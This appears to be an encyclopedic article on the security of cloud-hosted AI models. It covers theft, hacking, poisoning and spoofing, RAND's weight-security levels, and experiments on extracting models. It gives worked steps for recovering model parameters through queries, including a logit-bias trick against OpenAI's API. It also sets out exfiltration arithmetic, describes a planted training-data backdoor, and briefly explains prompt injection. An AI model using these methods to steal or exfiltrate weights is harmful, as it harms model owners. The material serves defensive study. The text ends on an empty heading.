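# Security of AI systems in the cloud: theft, hacking, data manipulation and spoofing

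## What an AI system in the cloud consists of and how it can be attacked

The security of AI systems in the cloud is the branch of computer security that covers machine-learning models running on rented or shared computers. In cloud computing, a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google runs a customer's work on its own machines. Few organisations own the hardware that a large model needs, so most rent it or send requests to a model that somebody else hosts. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs are useful. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

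The four types of attack on such systems are theft, hacking, data manipulation and spoofing. Following a single request is the easiest way to see where each one enters the system.

### From prompt to answer

When an employee types a question into a program that uses a hosted model, the program sends the text, called the prompt, over an encrypted connection to the provider's API gateway. (An API, or application programming interface, lets customers send inputs and get outputs back without seeing the weights.) The gateway checks the form of the request and counts the customer's requests so that it can reject them if there are too many. Identity and access controls then check which account is asking and whether it may use this model. A thief with a copy of the customer's key also passes this check and can use the model at the customer's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking.

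Many services then run the prompt through a filter for harmful instructions, and run the answer through another filter before returning it to the user. Microsoft tells its customers that an AI platform needs both filters.

Serving software such as vLLM then breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), queues it, and usually processes it together with other users' requests, because a graphics processor that handles one request at a time wastes most of its capacity. The serving software typically runs in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and limits which parts of the machine the program can access. Containers on one machine commonly share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the boundary between them can let a program in one container reach the others.

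The graphics processor holds the weights in its memory, loaded from the provider's storage. It produces the answer one token at a time and keeps intermediate results for each conversation to avoid repeating work. Because those results derive from the user's text, one customer's data leaks to another if the software assigns them to the wrong user. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists this leak among the ways into the serving stack, along with stolen credentials. Researchers are still studying how to keep users' data separate inside the graphics processor. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) presents a system that tracks whose data goes where inside the processor, and describes it as the first of its kind for serving language models.

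The system returns the answer to the employee, and logging services record the event. Investigators depend on these logs after a break-in, but the logs can also hold another copy of what the employee wrote.

The number and location of copies depend on the service and the model. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for renting models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into an account that only the Bedrock team can enter, so the developer does not see logs, prompts or answers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, however, customers who want to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 must first agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic and to have them retained for up to 30 days. Even if these customers run their own accounts without mistakes, they still depend on another company's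 storage.

### Training

Training uses much the same parts in a different arrangement. Engineers gather text or images into cloud storage, clean them, and sometimes pay people to label them. An orchestrator, a program that starts and manages containers, spreads the job over many graphics processors, sometimes thousands. These process the data in batches, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. Engineers then tune the model on a smaller, selected dataset, test it, and copy it to the serving machines.

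A training system does not need a public gateway, which removes one route of attack. But much of the data comes from outsiders, and researchers need direct access to code, data and checkpoints. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes research clusters that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and use the orchestrator Kubernetes. It ranks unreleased weights as the asset that most needs protection and identifies the difficulty of securing the system while giving researchers enough access to do their work.

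### Who secures what

The provider and the customer share the work of securing the system, and the division depends on what the customer rents. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) describes the usual division. A customer who rents bare infrastructure (virtual machines, storage, networks) secures the operating system and everything that runs on it, while the provider secures the hardware and tenant isolation, the separation between customers who share machines. With a rented platform, the provider also secures the operating system and the platform software, and the customer secures its own code and settings. With a finished product, such as hosted email, the provider secures the application too. The customer is always responsible for its data, its accounts and its decisions about who gets access.

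The division of responsibility also varies between AI services. For Copilot, a finished assistant, Microsoft accepts responsibility for maintaining the model, the plugins and the safety systems. For Azure AI, a platform on which customers build their own applications, Microsoft shares responsibility with the customer for the model's design, tuning and integration.

The NSA warns that customers often assume the provider does more than it does. Providers have no duty to notice when an intruder exploits a customer's mistake. Customers usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure themselves and have to rely on outside assessors. The Atlantic Council (2026) points out that providers also do not disclose every flaw they fix in their own systems.

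### What a thief of software gains

Stolen software can be put to use sooner than stolen plans for a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress, illustrates this with the F-35 fighter, an example it takes from Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. China might steal the plans of the aircraft, but would then need years to find the materials and develop the manufacturing. A thief can use stolen code immediately and copy it without limit. The theft also leaves the owner's copy in place, so there is no missing file to alert the owner.

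The claim that a thief can use stolen weights "immediately" needs qualifying for the largest models. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who has led work on protecting weights at the research institute RAND, gives rough figures. A thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and running a language model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The thief still needs some computing power, people who know machine learning, and perhaps the exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal. The claim is therefore roughly right for a state or a large company, but a lone criminal may not have the hardware to run such a large model.

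Attackers can take more than a model's weights. RAND treats the methods behind a model as a separate problem, because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads and are much harder to secure than a file. A customer can also copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, requires no break-in but seems to yield a less capable model. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

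### The four attacks

Andrew Lohn of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts attacks on machine learning by whether the defender loses the integrity of the system's output, the confidentiality of what the system holds, or its availability. The table sorts the four attacks the same way and lists the least access an attacker might need for each.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Least access that may be enough | What the owner loses |
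|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Copies the weights, the methods or the behaviour | Queries, for behaviour; an insider or a break-in, for weights and methods | Secrecy |
| Hacking | Breaks into accounts, software or machines | A stolen key, or an account on the same platform | Secrecy, integrity or availability |
| Data manipulation | Alters the data that a model learns from or looks up | Influence over part of the data | Integrity |
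| Spoofing | Feeds a working model an input made to mislead it | Queries, or control over something the model will process | Integrity, sometimes secrecy |

Anyone who can pay can send queries. A person who edits public web pages or labels images for a contractor may influence training data without having access to the cloud. An attacker with an account on the same platform can run programs on the victim's machines, where only tenant isolation separates the two. Insiders at the developer, the provider or the customer are already past most of the defences, and someone with physical access to the server can try to read its memory directly.

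*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) counts the cloud provider, its cluster administrators and other tenants among the possible attackers. It concludes that confidential computing is currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data and models encrypted in memory during use and proves to the owner what code is running. The conclusion covers leaks and interference from the machine the model runs on, but not deceptive inputs such as doctored pictures, which a model will misread on encrypted hardware just as it would anywhere else.

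### An air force's image service

Suppose that an air force sends drone footage to a cloud service, where a model marks vehicles for analysts to examine. Armed forces have good reason to want such a system. The Congressional Research Service quotes a figure of more than 11,000 US military drones, with far too few people to go through the footage. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning, and US forces have used the project's algorithms to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025).

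An engineer at the contractor that built the model might steal it by copying the weights, then sell them to the enemy. The copy would be useful to the enemy mainly for testing camouflage. The enemy could photograph its own missile launchers under different nets and run the pictures through the copy until it finds a net that hides them from the model. The air force's service would run normally during this testing.

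A hacker with a stolen administrator's key can do more. He can read the stored footage to learn where the drones have flown, change the marks before the analysts see them, or shut the service down on the morning of an attack.

Data manipulation has to start before the model is trained. For example, a worker labelling training images for an air force could tag every launcher that has a white stripe on its roof as a truck, and the model would learn this rule along with everything else. This creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the chosen trigger, in this case the stripe. The air force's acceptance tests would miss the backdoor if no test image showed a stripe.

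An enemy can spoof the system without any contact with the cloud, by painting a misleading pattern on the launcher. The Congressional Research Service describes two experiments that make this plausible. In one, researchers who had the training data and algorithm of a vehicle's image classifier put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign. Later, a team at MIT got a classifier to label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter without having its training data or algorithm. Neither experiment used a launcher seen from a drone, so they show that classifiers can be fooled but not whether this would work in the military case. If such a pattern did work, it could work on every drone's footage at once, because the same model processes all of it. The stolen weights would give the enemy the kind of inside knowledge that the tape experiment relied on.

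### Three positions

People who work on these problems disagree about where most of the danger lies, and so about what to pay for next.

One view is that AI security is mostly ordinary cloud security. Sara Ann Brackett, writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that weights, training data and research methods are only as secure as the weakest component of the infrastructure that holds them. The NSA blames many cloud breaches on misconfiguration by customers. *CISA Praises NSA Cloud Security Guidance*, published by MeriTalk, lists the NSA's four classes of cloud weakness as supply chains, shared tenancy, poor access control and misconfiguration, none of which is specific to AI. *Inference-Layer Security* gives a practical reason to start with ordinary cloud defenses, which is that the provider sees all the traffic and has well-tested tools, such as rate limits and blocklists, that work with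 any model. If this view is right, break-ins at AI companies should be much like those at other companies.

The opposing view is that models have weaknesses no patch can remove. A programmer fixes ordinary software by changing the faulty lines, but a model's mistake results from millions or billions of weights acting together, so there is no line to change, and retraining may only move the mistake elsewhere. Lohn calls machine-learning systems "rife with vulnerabilities". In 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported that nobody had a foolproof defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model then processes as if they were its user's commands. The painted launcher is the clearest case for this view, since the model can mislabel it even when every password and log is in order. Experiments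 are needed to determine whether such weaknesses are permanent or merely unsolved, and the 2024 report may be out of date because the field changes quickly.

A third group holds that the most capable models need facilities built to resist states. It usually measures security by the five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined, which run from protection against amateurs to protection against the top operations of the most capable states. A commentary in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cites Chinese intrusions at Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies. If those organisations could not keep the intruders out, an AI developer with ordinary defences probably cannot either. OpenAI says that it strengthens its protections as its models become more capable, but this is the company's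 own account and does not show whether the protections would hold. Stronger facilities would protect the weights and the machines but do little about the painted launcher.

### What the evidence can show

Expert threat models, such as RAND's, draw on interviews with specialists and on published work. They can show which attack routes experts consider open, but not how often attackers use them. A laboratory experiment proves that an attack is possible under conditions chosen by the researchers, which may make the attack easier than it would be against a real service. A security test of a live platform goes further, because it proves that a real service was vulnerable on the day of the test, but it does not show whether an attacker had already found the vulnerability.

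Case reports describe what adversaries have actually done, but they cover only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. The NSA thinks that breaches probably happen more often than organisations report them. Surveys record what respondents know or believe about their own systems, rather than what has happened to those systems. Field measurements are more reliable but cover less. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) scanned the internet daily, over 362 observed days, for exposed servers running Ollama, a program with which people host language models on their own machines. Many of the servers appeared for a single day, while others stayed exposed persistently. A scan like this can establish how many servers were exposed and for how long, but other evidence is needed to tell whether anyone broke into them.

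## Expert threat models: how model weights could be stolen

The five security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published to give AI companies and governments a shared way to discuss theft. The study covers attempts to steal or copy the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It excludes data poisoning, and also prompt injection unless the hidden text makes a machine run code, because weight thieves are less likely to need these attacks.

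### How RAND made its estimates

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent people in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, government documents, company security reports and press coverage.

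It used this material to list attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. It included a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. A real case was any successful attack on a digital system, whether or not the system belonged to an AI company.

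The experts then scored the feasibility of each route from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if getting them out takes further steps. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk.

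Attackers can try more than once, so a modest score can still mean a serious threat. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

RAND's team showed the experts its tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the routes. The published scores are therefore the team's judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average. The team also discarded any opinion that a known case contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

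### The 38 routes

| Category | Routes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the owner has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Forging the credentials that a login system issues |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
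| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out the weights from answers to queries |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from the hardware |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in the building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting software that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Only five of the 38 routes are specific to AI. This supports the view that, at least for theft, AI security is mostly ordinary security, although RAND lowered the AI-specific share by leaving out poisoning and most prompt injection. The experts were also unusually unsure about those five routes, and most agreed that nobody knew how feasible these attacks were or would become.

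Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A developer can encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have the model stolen because a researcher left another copy on a poorly guarded server.

### How the odds change with the attacker

RAND's lowest class of attacker consists of amateurs and of hackers who attack at random. The second class is professionals making a moderate effort, and the third is criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations and insiders. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and the top states can run more than 100 of these a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. The same intelligence agency can therefore belong to the fourth class in one operation and the fifth in another.

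All five classes of attacker can use phishing, which means tricking an employee into handing over credentials. RAND found that amateurs could do it on an enormous scale, and that it worked very well against companies without technical defences. For $400 a month, attackers could rent a kit that gets past common forms of two-step login. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, broke into Microsoft and Nvidia partly by phishing. More money and skill help an attacker less with phishing than with most other methods, because the weakest attackers already do well.

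Zero-days, flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about, change an attacker's odds much more. A zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an amateur would rarely have one, while a rich criminal group could buy one. Capable states can collect them in bulk. China, for instance, requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before the maker. RAND treats a large stock of zero-days as a different kind of threat, because an attacker with 50 can break through the monitoring software and back-up defences that would stop an attacker with two.

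Breaking the encryption or authentication behind a login system is harder still. RAND expected only a few capable states to be able to break well-established encryption. But once a state has paid for the ability, each use costs little, and RAND thought the state could use it 10,000 times a year.

This last estimate may already be out of date. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the NSA warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. If AI models can find weaknesses in encryption, a thief who steals one could use it in later thefts.

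The experts gave eight of the 38 routes the lowest score for the first three classes of attacker and a higher score for states. A company that plans only for criminals might never consider these routes.

### What each security level requires

Each security level is meant to stop one class of attacker. If the experts scored an attack route above 1 for that class, RAND generally included defences against the route in that level. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

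| Level | Operations it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Not specified | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals | Not specified | A qualified team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | At least 24 people, or 5% of all staff if that is more |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 | About 100 people |
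| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | An added team that searches for zero-days |

A layer counts as independent only if it should hold when every other layer has failed. The number of independent layers doubles from one level to the next because stronger attackers have more zero-days to use against them.

SL1 consists of common good practices, such as two-step login, access logs and prompt software updates. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and issues physical security keys that resist phishing. It also pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

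At **SL3**, the developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines it shares with no other organisation. This already rules out much ordinary cloud service. If the developer uses a cloud, RAND wants a separate network for sensitive data, such as AWS's GovCloud.

Even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. They can use a reviewed program that accepts text and returns only the model's answer, run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work freely in a sealed room on a computer with no outside connections. RAND suggests allowing 100 people to run their own code on the server, 50 to use the sealed room, and only 20 to make copies of the weights.

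At least two people approve every change to sensitive code. The developer runs background checks on all employees and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. It also hires an elite team to attack its systems, and gives that team the source code and an employee's credentials to simulate an insider attack.

**SL4.** At this level, RAND does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights stay in a physically separate installation, which can be one machine or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside goes through special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, and cables with limited capacity restrict the flow of data. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, which require at least a separate room for the developer's machines.

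SL4 also requires confidential computing. The experts backed it overwhelmingly, even though the versions available for graphics processors in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with several employees' accounts cannot propose and approve one overnight. Investors are vetted, and the security team can veto product decisions, even commercially important ones.

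**SL5.** The developer trains the model on a network with no connection to the outside world. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. If somebody loses an encryption key, the data cannot be recovered, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. The developer writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and protects the weights the way the US government protects its most secret intelligence.

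A model on an isolated network cannot serve paying customers, so for public use RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that would hold the weights and run the model but have no way to release the weights. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, guard their most sensitive keys in a similar way, but RAND knew of no such device for a large AI model.

### How long it takes to move the weights out

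Several of these measures rely on the size of the file. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, which is 1 terabyte (TB) or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Copying the weights at 1 megabit per second takes about 93 days, a thousand times as long as at 1 gigabit per second. The slower connection gives defenders three months to notice a theft that could otherwise finish overnight.

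A thief can shorten both times by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the transfer takes about 1.1 hours or 46 days. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will do this, because models still work fairly well at that precision. Many models also consist of parts that work on different inputs, so even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if stolen. A quarter of the smaller file would take under 12 days to transfer at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

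At SL3, RAND suggests that a server on which researchers run their own code might be allowed to release 400 kilobytes an hour, which comes to 3.5 gigabytes (GB) a year, or 0.35 percent of the 1 TB model. Another suggestion is to give each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would then need 1,000 months to take the whole file. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or 10 if the weights were stored at half a byte per parameter, so the ceiling on accounts matters as much as the quota.

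SL4 applies a limit to the whole installation. RAND's example is 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the 1 TB model, that averages about 12,700 bits per second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem.

A busy public service cannot work within the SL4 limit. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a service sending 100,000 customers 50 tokens a second each would transmit 160 megabits per second. Any limit on the whole site must be at least that high. A thief using all of that capacity could move the 1 TB file in about 14 hours. An intruder who disguised the weights as answers and added only 10% to normal traffic would need about six days, and ordinary swings in demand might hide the increase. The SL4 limit would prevent this theft, but the service could then handle only about eight customers at a time.

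The developer could divide its service among many installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. An attacker who broke into 20 of them could then steal a different twentieth of the file from each and have the whole file within a year.

Limits work better on narrower channels. RAND also proposes limiting each customer's account to, for example, 100 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, a single account would need about 79 years to receive 1 TB, but a thousand accounts would need only a month. RAND therefore wants developers to add up suspicious activity across accounts and to look for large amounts of output that no human could read.

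RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be an extremely useful defence and hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. The figures above support the first view for a research server, which can do its job with little output, and the second for a popular chatbot.

### Why methods are harder to guard

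No limit on outgoing data would protect the methods behind a model. A two-page description of a new training technique, about 6,000 characters long, would pass through the SL4 limit in under four seconds, and an engineer could also remember it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to nearly tripling the available computing power each year. A rival who learns these methods can save years of work and apply them to its own models.

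The team identified 44 routes by which insights could leak. The experts rated human intelligence and lapses by the developer's staff or in its procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, whereas weaker attackers cannot use some of the routes for stealing weights at all. An employee may innocently reveal a method in a conference talk or a casual conversation, and technical controls alone will not prevent this.

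Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, which means dividing people, documents and systems so that few employees know a complete method. They define five insight security levels to match the five classes of attacker. The first two consist of good practice that places little burden on a company. The third adds formal document classification, a programme against insider threats and a network divided into separate parts. The fourth and fifth could involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

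These levels apply in addition to those for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at only level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. The team does not tell companies which insights deserve protection, but it advises companies that may need the top levels to start planning now for measures that take a long time, such as secure buildings and personnel vetting.

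Protecting a method disrupts a developer's work more than protecting weights does, because the developer must restrict whom researchers talk to and what they may read. Most staff can work as before when access to the weights file is restricted.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

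Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the security of both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). A rating around SL3 would mean the companies can probably keep out criminals but not a capable state that makes a serious effort.

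Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers required more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which companies and government had to work together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reported.

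Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report, according to Free Press Journal, that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the level required. The admission about its own defences is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. It also fits a rating slightly below SL3, the level at which RAND expects protection against insiders. The claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can hardly inspect their defences.

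### The dispute over SL5

In 2024 RAND said that no developer could yet achieve SL5. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It had tried to leave out measures that depended on new scientific research, so it saw the remaining work mainly as development, which would take years and probably need help from national security agencies.

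Besides the timetable, the experts in RAND's report disagreed about how well any security measures could work against the top states. At one extreme, some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including these states. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by such a state. SL4 and SL5 would waste money if the first group is right, and would add little safety if the second is. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that one "could plausibly" claim would stop most such operations.

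Experts disagree just as much about restricting access to weights when doing so slows research. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Restrictions would disrupt research well below SL5. RAND acknowledges that many existing research practices break its SL3 rules, because popular software for finding faults in a model or studying how it works inside needs full access to the weights. The rules would therefore hinder some research into whether models are safe.

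Rosen acknowledges that stronger security would slow the tuning and improvement of models, make companies less competitive and carry a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She still wants the US government to become more involved by sharing its expertise and its classified assessments of foreign threats. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, goes further and says that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND thanked Neuberger for contributing to its 2024 study, so her view is not wholly independent of the scale behind the ratings.

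A security requirement for all developers would answer one objection, that a company tightening its security alone will fall behind its rivals. But it would not produce the tamper-proof device that SL5 needs for public use. SL5 therefore looks more attainable for a model still in training, or one that a developer keeps for its own staff on an isolated site, than for one that millions of customers use over the internet.

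### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has tested RAND's scores against a record of known attacks on AI developers. A test would need counts of both failed and successful attempts by each class of attacker, but the most important attempts remain secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that counting detected attacks would understate the danger. That conclusion is sound, but the same secrecy would make it hard for an outsider to show that the scores are too high.

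The list of attack routes deserves more trust than the scores, because attackers have used the vast majority of the routes against real systems. The scores are more reliable for weak attackers than for strong ones. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the measures in SL1 and SL2, but they differed widely over supply chains, physical break-ins, human intelligence operations and the abilities of states. Whether a developer should pay for SL4 or SL5 depends on these disputed areas.

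Developers could supply some of the missing evidence by testing their own defenses. At SL4, RAND already asks them to have a team try to smuggle information out of the protected installation. If several developers published how many attempts of each kind succeeded, researchers could compare the results with the experts' scores. The comparison would be more informative about criminals than about states, since a hired team is unlikely to have 50 zero-days to use in a test.

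## Experiments on copying a model through its interface

A customer can learn a great deal about a hosted model by sending it inputs and studying the answers, without access to the weights file. Researchers call this model extraction. Some attackers want the exact weights, also called parameters. Others want a copy that behaves like the original on every input, including the ones it gets wrong. An enemy who tests camouflage against an air force's image model needs this second kind of copy, because a net that hides a launcher from a similar model may not hide it from the real one. A rival company usually wants only the model's abilities and does not care whether its own model makes the same mistakes.

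### Solving for the parameters

The classic attack on exact parameters comes from Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Its simplest target is logistic regression, a small model that turns a list of d numbers into a probability p. The model multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results together with a constant b (the bias), and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

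p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The right-hand side is linear in the weights and the bias, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. With d + 1 well-chosen queries, the attacker can find them all.

Suppose that a bank's model estimates from two inputs whether an applicant will repay a loan. The attacker sends three queries:

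- (0, 0) returns 0.5. Since ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0, the bias is 0.
- (1, 0) returns 0.881. Since ln(0.881 ÷ 0.119) ≈ 2, the first weight is 2.
- (0, 1) returns 0.269. Since ln(0.269 ÷ 0.731) ≈ −1, the second weight is −1.

The attacker can now work out the bank's answer for any applicant without asking the bank. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that in the 2016 experiments, an average of 41 queries produced copies of such models whose outputs always matched the originals' in testing. Tramèr and colleagues also devised an attack on decision trees and attacked two commercial services online, BigML and Amazon.

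One defence is to round the probabilities. If the bank's model returned only one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.9 and 0.3 and calculate weights of about 2.2 and −0.85. These are poor estimates, but more queries would improve them. Rounding would also prevent the bank's own staff from distinguishing an applicant at 0.86 from one at 0.94.

The bank could go further and return only "yes" or "no". The attacker would then search for inputs at which the answer flips. In this example they lie on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0, which reveals the ratio of the weights but not their size. A copy built this way would approve the same applicants as the original, but the attacker could not recover the original's confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only labels are less effective but can still do harm.

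Later researchers recovered small neural networks almost exactly. Their methods do not work on commercial language models, which are far larger, have more complicated parts and return answers of limited precision. These models also take words as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes.

### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) got around these obstacles in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by targeting only the last layer. Just before a language model picks its next token, it holds a list of h numbers that summarise the text so far, where h is the model's hidden width, typically a few thousand. The last layer multiplies this list by a large table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. All those scores therefore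 depend on only a few thousand numbers, which leaves a pattern that an outsider can detect.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden width of two, and a last layer that always makes the third score the sum of the other two. Two prompts might produce the scores (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 5), and another might produce (5, 6, 11), which is twice the first list plus the second. However many prompts the attacker sends, every new list will be a combination of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the hidden width is two.

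For a real model, the attacker sends several thousand random prompts, stacks the resulting lists of scores in a matrix and calculates how many of the lists are independent. Rounding errors distort this count, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, they estimated the width as 2,047. The attacker can then use standard algebra to factor the same matrix and recover the last layer, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way. For models of the usual design, no number of queries can undo this mixing completely.

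No commercial service gave customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to tokens of their choice. The researchers used the bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, beside a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the bonus from the results. Each query revealed four scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries per prompt.

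With OpenAI's permission, the researchers copied the whole last layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also measured the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200, and estimated that copying the last layer would cost $2,000 for that model and $8,000 for another version of GPT-3.5. They did not copy either of those layers, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI confirmed that all the hidden widths they measured were correct.

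The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it has about 131 million parameters (32,000 × 4,096), under 2 percent of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4 percent. The last layer alone is not enough to run a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer beneath it. But the hidden width gives a competitor a clue to the model's overall size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret.

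Both companies changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the logit bias would stop every version of the attack that the researchers developed, but some customers use it to keep a model's output within a required format. A milder measure is to prevent customers from using the bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. That would raise the estimated cost for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to roughly $20,000, which a company or a state could easily afford.

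### From equal behaviour to borrowed abilities

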